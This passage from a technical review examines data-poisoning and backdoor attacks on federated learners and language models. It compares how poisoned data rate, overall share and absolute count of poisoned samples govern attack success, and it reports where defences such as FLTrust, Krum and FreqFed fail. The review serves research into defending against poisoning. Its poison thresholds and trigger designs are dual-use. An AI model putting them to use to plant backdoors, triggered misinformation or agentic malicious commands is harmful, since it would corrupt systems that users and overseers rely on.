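With $p = 5\%$ and $\tau = 5$, the two answers are 100 steps and about 3.4 million steps. The simulations fell between the two. The trainers take turns, so each malicious update enters the model in full, whereas federated averaging dilutes it first. Language models show a similar effect when learning ordinary facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* describes a "learnability threshold", the interval between repetitions beyond which the model forgets a fact each time and never learns it.

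 That paper (2024) also found that training with smaller batches shortens the interval.

The one-weight model gives a rough idea of how slow forgetting must be for a low-rate attack to work. The margin is again 4, the learning rate is 0.1, and each round has 100 local steps. If honest training removes a fixed fraction of the trigger's weight each round, the flip happens only when the attackers' average push at $w = 4$ exceeds the amount removed. The table gives this limit as a half-life, the time honest training would take to halve the weight if the attack stopped.

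| Attack | Average push per round at the threshold | Half-life needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 clients in every round, rate 100% | 0.109 | 25 rounds |
| 5 of 100 clients in every round, rate 10% | 0.022 | 125 rounds |
| 5 of 100 clients in every round, rate 1% | 0.0025 | about 1,100 rounds |
| 1 of 50 clients in 5% of rounds, rate 10% | 0.0004 | about 6,400 rounds |

*BackFed* found that the fixed patch stayed above 50% success for 48 and 263 rounds. These lifespans are not the same as the half-life of a weight, but they suggest that the half-life is tens to hundreds of rounds. On that scale, five persistent attackers could succeed with fully poisoned data and might succeed at a 10% rate. At 1%, honest training would probably erase the trigger faster than they could build it up. In the last row, the phone federation with 0.1% of clients compromised, the model would have to retain the trigger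 for thousands of rounds for the attack to succeed.

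## What experiments in federated learning found

Few federated learning experiments change only the poisoned data rate. Most keep the rate fixed and add compromised clients, while others change the size of the attacker's dataset or multiply the attacker's updates. Their results can look contradictory if the reader doesn't know which quantity each study changed.

### Adding clients at a fixed rate

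In the doodle federation, Perifanis and Pavlidis kept the backdoor's poisoned data rate at 20% and varied the number of malicious clients. The model was already accurate when federated training began, because they had first trained the whole network on 40,000 drawings on one machine. They then froze everything except the last layer, whose 12,810 parameters turn the network's internal features into ten class scores. All ten clients trained this layer for 50 rounds, with one pass over their data per round.

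| Malicious clients | Their share of the data | Poison count | Overall poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 242 | 2.0% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 843 | 6.8% | 21.87% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 1,234 | 10.0% | 31.27% |
| 10 | 100% | 2,462 | 20.0% | 54.71% |

With three, five and ten malicious clients, attack success exceeded the background rate by about 3 percentage points for each percentage point of poisoned samples in the overall data. At that ratio, a single malicious client should have added about 6 points, but it added 0.3. This suggests a threshold between overall poisoned shares of 2.0% and 6.8%.

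That threshold probably depends on how long training lasts. With five malicious clients, the attack's success rate was still rising at the end, from 27.31% to 31.27% over the last ten rounds. With ten, it passed 50% only at round 38. The clients used no weight decay, so under the one-weight model a single client's backdoor would need more rounds but could still work. Fifty rounds are too few to test this.

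The frozen network also limits the attacker, because the last layer can use only features that the network already computes. If clients trained the whole network, it could learn to detect the white patch.

The poison count, the overall share and the malicious clients' weight all rose together because the rate never changed. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that attack strength depends on how much poisoned data reaches the average, but the malicious clients' weight would explain the five backdoor results equally well.

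Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions. Ten clients with IID data trained small add-on modules for 100 rounds and left the original parameters frozen. The trigger, placed in the question, was either the word "Firstly" or a meaningless pair of letters. The backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one client had a poisoned data rate of 10%, and more than 60% of the time when four clients did.

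### Flipped labels at three clients and at five

Label flipping had no effect with five malicious clients holding half of the data, but had some effect with three holding a third. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients at random for each run, so the group of five was not just the group of three with two more added. Each malicious client relabelled all its circles as donuts, and some clients had far more circles than others, so the number of flipped labels depended on which clients were drawn.

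The table orders the runs by the share of circles relabelled. The poisoned data rates and overall shares follow from the published counts.

| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Share of all circles | Average poisoned data rate | Overall poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 296 | 21.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 888 | 64.3% | 21% | 7.2% | 12.60% |
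| 10 | 1,381 | 100% | 11% | 11.2% | 97.80% |

The five clients held only 296 circles, while the other five held 1,085 correctly labelled ones. Correct labels therefore outnumbered wrong ones by almost four to one, but flipped labels need roughly a majority to change the model's answer. The group of three had that majority. Its attack was still slowly gaining strength when training ended, rising from 11.80% at round 40 to 12.60% at round 50.

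The three clients had limited weight in the average, and they also had to change a model that could already recognise circles when the attack began. Of the 500 test circles, 403 came from the original training set, which may have made it harder to get the model to misclassify them.

The average poisoned data rate predicts these outcomes poorly. It was almost twice as high with three malicious clients as with ten, yet the attack succeeded nearly eight times as often with ten. Ranking the runs by the share of circles relabelled, or by the overall poisoned share, gives the same order as ranking them by outcome.

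### A low rate at every client

Zhao and colleagues also spread poison evenly over all ten clients, none of them malicious, as might happen if they all used the same contaminated public data. At a poisoned data rate of 2%, the backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time. Its success rate levelled off near 95% once the poisoned data rate reached 6%. With 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate ranged from 92.79% to 99.51% across the two models, two question sets and two kinds of trigger.

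The next table combines these results with those from experiments in which only some clients had poisoned data. The overall shares are calculated on the assumption that all clients had equal amounts of data.

| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned data rate at each | Overall poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
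| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | about 95% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to 99.5% |

Spreading 2% poisoned data over every client seems to have worked at least as well as concentrating 4% in four clients, though the exact order is uncertain because the published figures are only lower bounds. If the overall share alone determined success, the 4% attack should have done much better.

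A possible explanation is that, in the toy model of averaging, the number of affected clients matters more than the poisoned data rate at each client when clients take many local steps.

The doodle results are consistent with this explanation. A single poisoned client out of ten produced almost no backdoor at an overall share of 2.0%, while ten language-model clients produced a strong one at the same share. But the two federations also differ in their models, triggers, numbers of rounds and trainable parameters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spreading the poison across clients.

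Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by searching, in steps of one percentage point, for the lowest poisoned data rate that gave 60% attack success. This rate fell as more clients held poisoned data. It would fall somewhat even if only the overall share of poisoned samples mattered, because twice as many clients would then need half the rate. Whether only the overall share matters can be tested by checking if the lowest rate multiplied by the share of clients holding poisoned data stays constant.

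### When the overall share does predict the damage

Bi and colleagues provide a better test for flipped labels, because they varied the number of manipulated clients and the poisoned data rate in separate experiments. They trained spam and malware detectors across 200 clients, and the server picked 20 of them each round.

They argue that poisoning some of a device's data is more realistic than poisoning all of it. An attacker can send disguised spam that a phone's owner mistakes for a genuine message, but cannot stop the owner from receiving and correctly labelling other messages. With 40% of clients manipulated, raising the poisoned data rate had the following effect.

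| Poisoned data rate | Accuracy lost, spam | Accuracy lost, malware |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 points | 1.21 points |
| 50% | 4.02 points | 1.26 points |
| 75% | 45.79 points | 1.54 points |
| 100% | 98.58 points | 9.27 points |

The experiment varied the poisoned data rate while keeping the number of manipulated clients the same. The spam detector's accuracy collapsed as the rate rose from 50% to 75%, while the malware detector lost little accuracy until the rate reached 100%.

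The last spam figure is suspicious. The unpoisoned detector's accuracy was 98.58%, so a drop of 98.58 points means the poisoned detector got every message wrong. Even a detector that labeled every message as spam would classify the actual spam correctly. This result seems unlikely when 60% of clients were still sending correct labels, so a failed run or evaluation is a plausible explanation.

In another experiment, Bi and colleagues fully poisoned between 1% and 40% of clients. The comparison below pairs the two experiments by overall poisoned share and shows the accuracy lost in percentage points.

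| Overall poisoned share | Spam, fewer clients at a 100% rate | Spam, 40% of clients at a lower rate | Malware, fewer clients at a 100% rate | Malware, 40% of clients at a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

For the spam detector, the overall share of poisoned samples predicts the damage fairly well. Among the bigger losses, the only large relative gap is at 20%, where the loss of 9.7 points has a reported spread of ±14.5. The malware losses are small throughout, and the loss of 3.3 points at 30% has a spread of ±3.4.

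These results may differ from the backdoor results partly because clean data counteract flipped labels but not an unusual trigger. If so, the damage from flipped labels depends on the share of wrong labels across all clients, whereas every client with a few poisoned samples can strengthen a backdoor.

Bi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data at each of the 20 organisations in a smaller federation, and the loss of accuracy was negligible. But when Zhao and colleagues used the same rate at all ten of their clients, the backdoor almost always worked. The overall poisoned share was therefore 10% in both experiments. The attacks had different aims, so a rate that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

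### Measuring the backdoor in the average update

To follow a backdoor as it enters the model, Zhao and colleagues define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. In each round, they average the updates from clients with poisoned data and, separately, those from clean clients. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate of the direction in which the poison pushes:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

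They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into a part along this direction, $P\Delta$, and the remainder, and compare their squared lengths:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P\Delta \rVert^2}$$

If the part along $\hat v$ has length 1 and the remainder has length 3, the ratio is 1/9.

In the experiments, the ratio went through the three phases of the backdoor signal. It rose quickly, peaked while the model was learning the association fastest, and declined over a long period once the model had learned the trigger. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected.

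The highest value of the ratio grew roughly in proportion to the share of affected clients, up to about half, and fell beyond that. A simple calculation predicts a steeper rise. If a share $\rho$ of equally weighted clients is affected, the combined update is

$$\Delta = \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,(\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}})$$

If the clean average is at right angles to the difference between the groups and neither changes in length, the ratio grows with $\rho^2$, so doubling the number of affected clients should quadruple it. The measured growth is slower, which could mean that the difference shrinks when more clients are affected. This may happen if the global model learns the trigger sooner, so that each client has less to add.

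The attack success rate keeps rising beyond one half, even though the ratio falls. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the shrinking clean group, whose average becomes an unreliable reference. The ratio is therefore better for showing how distinct the two groups are than for predicting whether an attack will work. When every client has poisoned data, the ratio is undefined because there is no clean group. This is the same setting in which a 2% rate was so effective.

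### What happened when the server intervened

Both 2026 experiments also tested defences, and in both, the defences helped as long as enough clients were clean.

Perifanis and Pavlidis used FLTrust, which relies on a small clean dataset at the server, in this case 1,000 drawings with 100 per class. Each round, the server trains a copy of the model's last layer on these drawings to get a reference update. It scores every client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the reference, counting negative scores as zero. It then rescales all updates to the length of the reference and averages them, weighted by score.

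| Attack | Malicious clients | Their weight, FedAvg | Their weight, FLTrust | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| Backdoor | 3 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
| Backdoor | 5 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| Backdoor | 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% |
| Label flipping | 3 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.60% | 0.80% |
| Label flipping | 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% |

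FLTrust gave all ten clients a positive score in every round of every run, so it never excluded any of them. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.25, compared with 0.39 to 0.43 for honest clients. The malicious clients' scores stayed positive because 80% of their data was clean, so most of each update still pointed in a useful direction.

Lower weights alone may not explain the improvement. With five malicious clients, FLTrust cut the effective overall share of poisoned data from 10.0% to about 5.3%. Linear interpolation between the plain-averaging results for 2.0% and 6.8% gives a success rate of about 15% at that share, but the measured rate was 4%. Perifanis and Pavlidis credit the rescaling, which stops a malicious client from sending an unusually long update. A dose-response curve that stays flat until about 5% and then climbs steeply would also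 fit the result.

FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. With five malicious clients, the attack's success rate rose from 3.00% to 4.02% in the last ten rounds. When every client relabelled its circles, the attack reached 80% success in round 9 with FLTrust, compared with round 7 without it.

A server may be able to detect a client that has poisoned only a small share of its data. The single label-flipping client had relabelled only 31 drawings, about 2.6% of its data, yet its average trust score was 0.23, compared with 0.39 for honest clients. The flipped labels may have changed its update enough to lower the score, but its data may also have been unusual before the attack. Only the same client's score in a run without the attack could show whether the flipped labels lowered it.

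The test favoured the defence because the server's clean drawings came from the same source as the test set and the attackers did not try to adapt to FLTrust.

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences that need no clean dataset. Krum picks the client update closest to its neighbours, and FreqFed analyses the frequency components of updates to find poisoned ones. Both kept backdoor success close to zero while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, and they lowered main-task accuracy by one or two points on average. The third, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median. Backdoor success against FoundationFL rose with the share of clients holding poisoned data, much as it did with no defence.

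All three defences failed once most clients held poisoned data. Krum failed because it uses only the update closest to its neighbours. That update was then likely to come from an affected client, and the honest minority's updates could not dilute it.

In this paper's experiments, Krum and FreqFed worked well at shares of affected clients where the undefended model learned the backdoor, including four in ten. They failed when clean clients were no longer the majority, which is likely if all clients train on the same contaminated source. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's summary, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against low-rate poison among honest clients.

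### Earlier experiments with large doses

Earlier studies mostly examined how many clients an attacker needs. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that without defences, a backdoor's success depended largely on the fraction of adversaries. They also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, so that clean data could counteract the backdoor.

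In their paper on distributed backdoors, Xie and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples in each batch of 64 from 1 to 64. They report that attack success first rises and then drops as this number grows, which matches their results on two of their image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When attackers poisoned the whole batch, the global model lost its performance on the main task and had to relearn it. Accuracy was back to normal when they measured it 90 and 40 rounds later.

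Handwritten digits are an exception at the highest poisoned data rate. With fully poisoned batches, the model classified every image as "2", so the attack success rate stayed at 100% while main-task accuracy was about 10%. Because the model gives this answer with or without a trigger, the 100% success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

The drop occurred because attackers on the image datasets in this test multiplied their updates by 100, a step that ordinary data poisoning lacks. The server added up ten updates and multiplied the sum by 0.01, so each malicious update entered the global model at full strength. A client that had ruined its own model could therefore ruin the global model too. Without the multiplication, the same client would have had a hundredth of that influence. The experiment shows that too high a rate can defeat a scaled-up backdoor, but it gives no reason to expect the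 same turning point under ordinary data poisoning.

A later attack caused a smaller loss of accuracy. In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) had three malicious clients plant different backdoors in a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. As they raised their poisoning ratio from 4 to 12, average attack success rose from 37% to 97%, while main-task accuracy fell from 53.0% to 48.3%. They also raised the amount of replayed backdoor samples, which makes the malicious updates more alike. Doubling that amount with the poisoning ratio fixed at 4 raised success from 37% to 79%, so much of the overall gain may have come from the replayed samples rather than the poisoning ratio.

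### Large datasets on very few clients

In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues instead kept the compromised clients' data fully mislabelled and varied the number of these clients and the amount of data each held. They consider it realistic for a compromised client to have at most 100 times as much data as an average one.

Their main CIFAR-10 test far exceeded that limit on data. The single compromised client among 1,000 had 50,000 mislabelled images, about half of all the images in the federation, yet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

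This is because the server took a plain average of 25 randomly chosen clients per round, so the attacker appeared in about one round in 40 and had 4% of the weight when it did. Averaged over all rounds, the poisoned share was 0.1%. If the server had weighted clients by dataset size, the attacker would have had about 98% of the weight in every round it joined.

The paper's statements about dataset size are not entirely consistent. Attackers with about 1,000 times the average client's data caused the losses of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and either 2 or 5 points on FEMNIST, the handwritten character dataset. Elsewhere, the paper describes the damage at that size as negligible, even with ten times as many compromised clients.

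Shejwalkar and colleagues' statements about smaller datasets also conflict. They say in one place that the damage at realistic sizes is negligible even with 10% of clients compromised, and in another that losses under plain averaging are "non-trivial and dataset dependent" when both dataset size and the share of compromised clients are realistic. They may partly be using "negligible" loosely, since they also describe the 2-point and 5-point losses as very low. The safest reading is that untargeted data poisoning from 0.1% of clients lowers accuracy by at most a few points, and by less when the attackers' datasets are smaller. The figures do not show the dataset size at which the damage begins.

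Based on these results, the researchers recommend limiting how much data each client may use. This prevents a compromised client from taking thousands of extra training steps and, if the server weights clients by the amount of data they have, from dominating the average. The limit does not lower the poisoned data rate, and it would not affect the contaminated language-model clients, which had ordinary amounts of data and a rate of only 2%.

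The same study also shows that a server can detect poisoned updates more easily when each comes from more poisoned samples, even if the poisoned data rate stays the same. In tests on FEMNIST, where the average client had about 24 samples, Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, accepted most poisoned updates when each came from about ten mislabelled samples. It rejected most of them when each came from slightly more than 24, although the rate was 100% in both cases. More samples meant more training steps, which made the update longer and more unusual.

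### What the later studies changed

In the 2022 study, data poisoning had no effect on federations of organisations, even under plain averaging. In the 2026 language-model experiments, it had a strong effect on a federation of similar size. The results are compatible because the 2022 attackers tried to lower overall accuracy, an effect that clean data counteract, while the 2026 poison contained a trigger.

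Later studies also varied which clients held poisoned data. Sun et al., Xie et al. and Shejwalkar et al. each studied a limited group of compromised clients. Bi et al. tested lower rates and a federation in which every organisation had some bad labels. Zhao et al. extended this idea to backdoors and found that widespread low-rate poison was much more effective. Perifanis and Pavlidis warned that when data is uneven, the number of malicious clients can be misleading unless one also counts the relevant samples they hold.

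| Study | Federation | What varied | Poisoned data rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 100 clients for images, 10 per round | Poisoned samples per batch | 1.6% to 100% | Success rises, then usually falls, with scaled-up updates |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 or 50 per round | Compromised-client share and dataset size | 100% | At 0.1% of clients, accuracy falls by 0.1 to about 5 points |
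| Bi and colleagues | 200 clients, 20 per round | Client share and rate, separately | 25% to 100% | At 40% of clients, a 25% rate costs about one point |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 clients | Client share and rate, separately | 2% to 10% | A 2% rate at every client gives over 70% backdoor success |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 10 clients, all in every round | Number of malicious clients | 20% for the backdoor | Success rises from 0.73% to 54.71% |

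The two 2026 studies, which report the lowest success rates, have only ten clients each. The smallest share of compromised clients they can test is therefore 10%, which is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Their results apply better to small groups of organisations than to phones.

Repeated runs are also rare. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and the language-model results have no error margins. The malware experiments suggest how much this can matter, since two tables give different losses, 8.0 and 9.3 points, for the same setting with 40% of clients fully poisoned. A difference that large would hide the effect of a low rate in many of these experiments.

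None of the studies tests several poisoned data rates with several shares of poisoned clients while holding the overall poisoned share fixed and repeating each run. The spam and malware experiments with flipped labels come close. For backdoors, the evidence that spreading poisoned samples across more clients makes them more effective consists of a few rounded figures from one federation of ten clients.

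## Share or absolute number: evidence from centrally trained models

Federated experiments have mostly raised the share of poisoned data and the number of poisoned samples together, so their results don't show which of the two determines whether an attack succeeds. Experiments on centrally trained language models can separate them. In central training, one organisation pools all the text and trains on it in batches, with no clients and no averaging. To attack a model trained on twenty times as much clean text, an attacker would need twenty times as many poisoned documents if the share matters, but no more than before if the number does.

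### 250 documents at every model size

In 2025, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every model size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count.

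The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, although the poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the largest.

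Three counts are too few to show that the required number is exactly constant. One model might need 110 documents and another 240, and both would fail at 100 and succeed at 250. The timing is more precise evidence, because backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents. The poisoned documents were spread at random through training, so models at the same stage had seen about the same number of them.

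The larger models also had more clean data, which makes it harder to separate the effect of model size from that of dilution. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn, which could offset some of the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the two effects because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size.

### Poison rates from 0.1% to 5%

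To test a wider range of rates, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned data. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Over 300 steps of 1,024 samples each, a rate of 0.1% amounts to about 300 poisoned samples and 5% to about 15,000.

The team compared runs after each had trained on the same number of poisoned samples. A run with 0.1% poisoned data had processed fifty times as much text as a run with 5%, yet the attack success rates were similar. The amount of clean training before the attack also made little difference. The team gave fully poisoned batches to three versions of the model that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and all three learned the backdoor strongly within four batches.

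The density of poisoned samples within a batch did matter, as the model needed more of them when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Training on 512 poisoned samples takes one step at the higher density and about five at the lower. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, so extra samples within one step contribute less. They did not test this directly. Gradient clipping, which limits how far a single step can move the model, could produce the same pattern.

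Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly. Three models with success rates near 100% were trained for at least 1,700 more steps. Their success rates declined at different speeds, and one that fell faster at first later overtook another. The number of poisoned samples therefore does not determine how long a backdoor lasts, and three models are too few to identify what does.

### Tens of samples in fine-tuning

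Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and again the number of poisoned samples largely determined success. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate, written as a fraction:

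$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. To keep the success rate constant when the dataset grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$, the attacker needs this many extra samples:

$$\frac{\ln(\ln n_2 / \ln n_1)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Under the formula, an attacker needs 3.4 times as many poisoned samples when the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. If only the share mattered, the attacker would need 100 times as many. The formula describes the data, and the team warns that other formulas could fit similarly well.

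The number of poisoned samples needed depends on how the model is trained. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave over 80% success whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. But in the smallest dataset, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The backdoor also almost disappeared when Llama was trained on all the poisoned samples first and then on 100,000 clean ones.

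Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with milder poison. They added a one-word trigger to harmful questions and gave "Sure" as the entire answer, so the training data contained no harmful answers. They used 5 to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. With more than about 50, the fine-tuned models almost always began their answers with "Sure" when the prompt contained the trigger. Fifty examples make up 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.5% of the largest.

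Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often continued past "Sure" to a harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases, but GPT-3.5 usually stopped there. An attacker can therefore reach the threshold for the trained response without getting the behaviour they want. Attack success was only about five times as high with the trigger as without it, so the models sometimes complied even when the trigger was absent.

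Both fine-tuning studies added one harmful question with a refusal for every poisoned example, so raising the poison count also gave the model more examples of when not to comply.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Such contrasting examples can be essential to an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the requests for them all included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests included other names or no name. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name Michael. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

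They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute German to either. Ordinary lists show that the task alone does not call for German. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the behaviour that transfers is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists changes linked to the task and the trigger, respectively, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The paper's illustrative values are $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3% transfer, and adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to 76%. In this model, once there are enough clean examples to make the contrast with the poisoned ones clear, the last term vanishes and only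 the number of poisoned examples matters.

The model did not learn to answer in German when it had too little similar clean data or fewer than about 500 poisoned lists. Success also fell again once batches contained less than one poisoned example on average. However, the gibberish backdoor still worked with far less than one poisoned document per batch, since 250 documents in 260 billion tokens is about one per billion tokens.

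Clarke and colleagues also tested an image classifier, using a white patch on handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The patch almost always worked on those digits with or without clean data, but clean data made it work much more often on other digits. The contrast between clean and poisoned examples therefore mattered for spreading the backdoor to new kinds of input. A federated client with a poisoned data rate of 100% has no clean examples to provide this contrast, although honest clients' updates might.

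### Where 250 documents were not enough

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result was about making models produce gibberish, and that those models were much smaller than the leading ones. The result does not establish that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder target than gibberish. They trained models from scratch, turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, and checked whether a trigger made the agents run a malicious command. Only the first stage of training contained poison. The later stages used example answers, human preferences and practice on command-line tasks.

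The table shows runs in which the trigger was a fixed string of rare characters. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produces the malicious command, which is a lenient measure.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
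| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The attack never worked with 250 documents. But the published shares imply that these documents were only about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. Using 2,500 of them is a fairer comparison with the earlier 250, and that number had almost no effect either.

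Neither the count nor the share predicts these results well. With 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model had by far the highest success rate, although its poisoned share was lower than the smallest model's. Each row is a single run, and chance affects the results a lot. When Hu and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter models with ten times as much poison, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

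The content of the poison had a clearer effect. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and used an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.7% with documents that stated the false rule in prose and 3.2% with sample conversations that demonstrated it. The smallest model reached only 13.1% with the same number and share of prose documents. For this attack, the number of poisoned documents needed seems to fall as models grow.

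These failures are consistent with the 250-document result, which measured a simpler behaviour immediately after pretraining. Souly and colleagues found their own language-switching backdoor easy to remove. About 100 German questions with English answers cut its success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples almost eliminated it in Pythia.

Some other attacks seem to need a minimum share of poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor. The finding that attacks need a constant number of poisoned samples, whatever the size of the dataset, is well supported for simple triggered behaviours but is not a general rule for poisoning.

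### Misinformation without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone. Alber and colleagues studied this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone describes the work as a response to medical models' reliance on unverified web text. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), even a small amount of false information could produce models that endanger patients. Clinicians judged the harm in the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

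There is less reason to expect a constant count for medical falsehoods, because they compete with true statements about the same drug or disease, much as flipped labels compete with correct ones. If a training corpus grows tenfold, it will probably contain about ten times as many accurate pages on a common drug, and the attacker would need more false pages to have the same effect. For an obscure drug that few pages mention, the required number might hardly change. The relevant measure is then the share of statements on that topic that are false, which can be high even when they are a tiny share of the whole corpus. A falsehood can also do harm without being in the majority, since a model that repeats it in 5% of answers can still hurt patients.

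Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that the topic of the clean data matters. They trained models to give false capital cities, such as Berlin for France. In one experiment, further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the falsehoods, and the false capital appeared in 146 of 165 answers afterwards, up from 121. In another, after training on the true capitals, the models preferred the correct answer in at least 96.4% of comparisons. These experiments did not vary the amount of clean data around a fixed number of false statements, but they support the idea that only clean data on the same subject counteract false statements.

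*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) allows a direct comparison of share and count. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger, and measured how often each model preferred the attacker's choice. They used the same poisoned shares for every model size but trained larger models on more text, so some runs had similar amounts of poison at very different shares. The token counts below are calculated from the paper's ratio of about 40 training tokens per parameter.

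| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise over an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the effect is similar although the share differs tenfold. At the same 0.01% share, the larger model shifted almost twice as much as the smaller one. The amount of poison therefore predicts these results better than the share does, even without a trigger. Model size also changed, however, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of poison. This may also be an easy case for the attacker, because ordinary web text probably seldom says outright that Airbus is better than Boeing, whereas accurate medical text is much more common.

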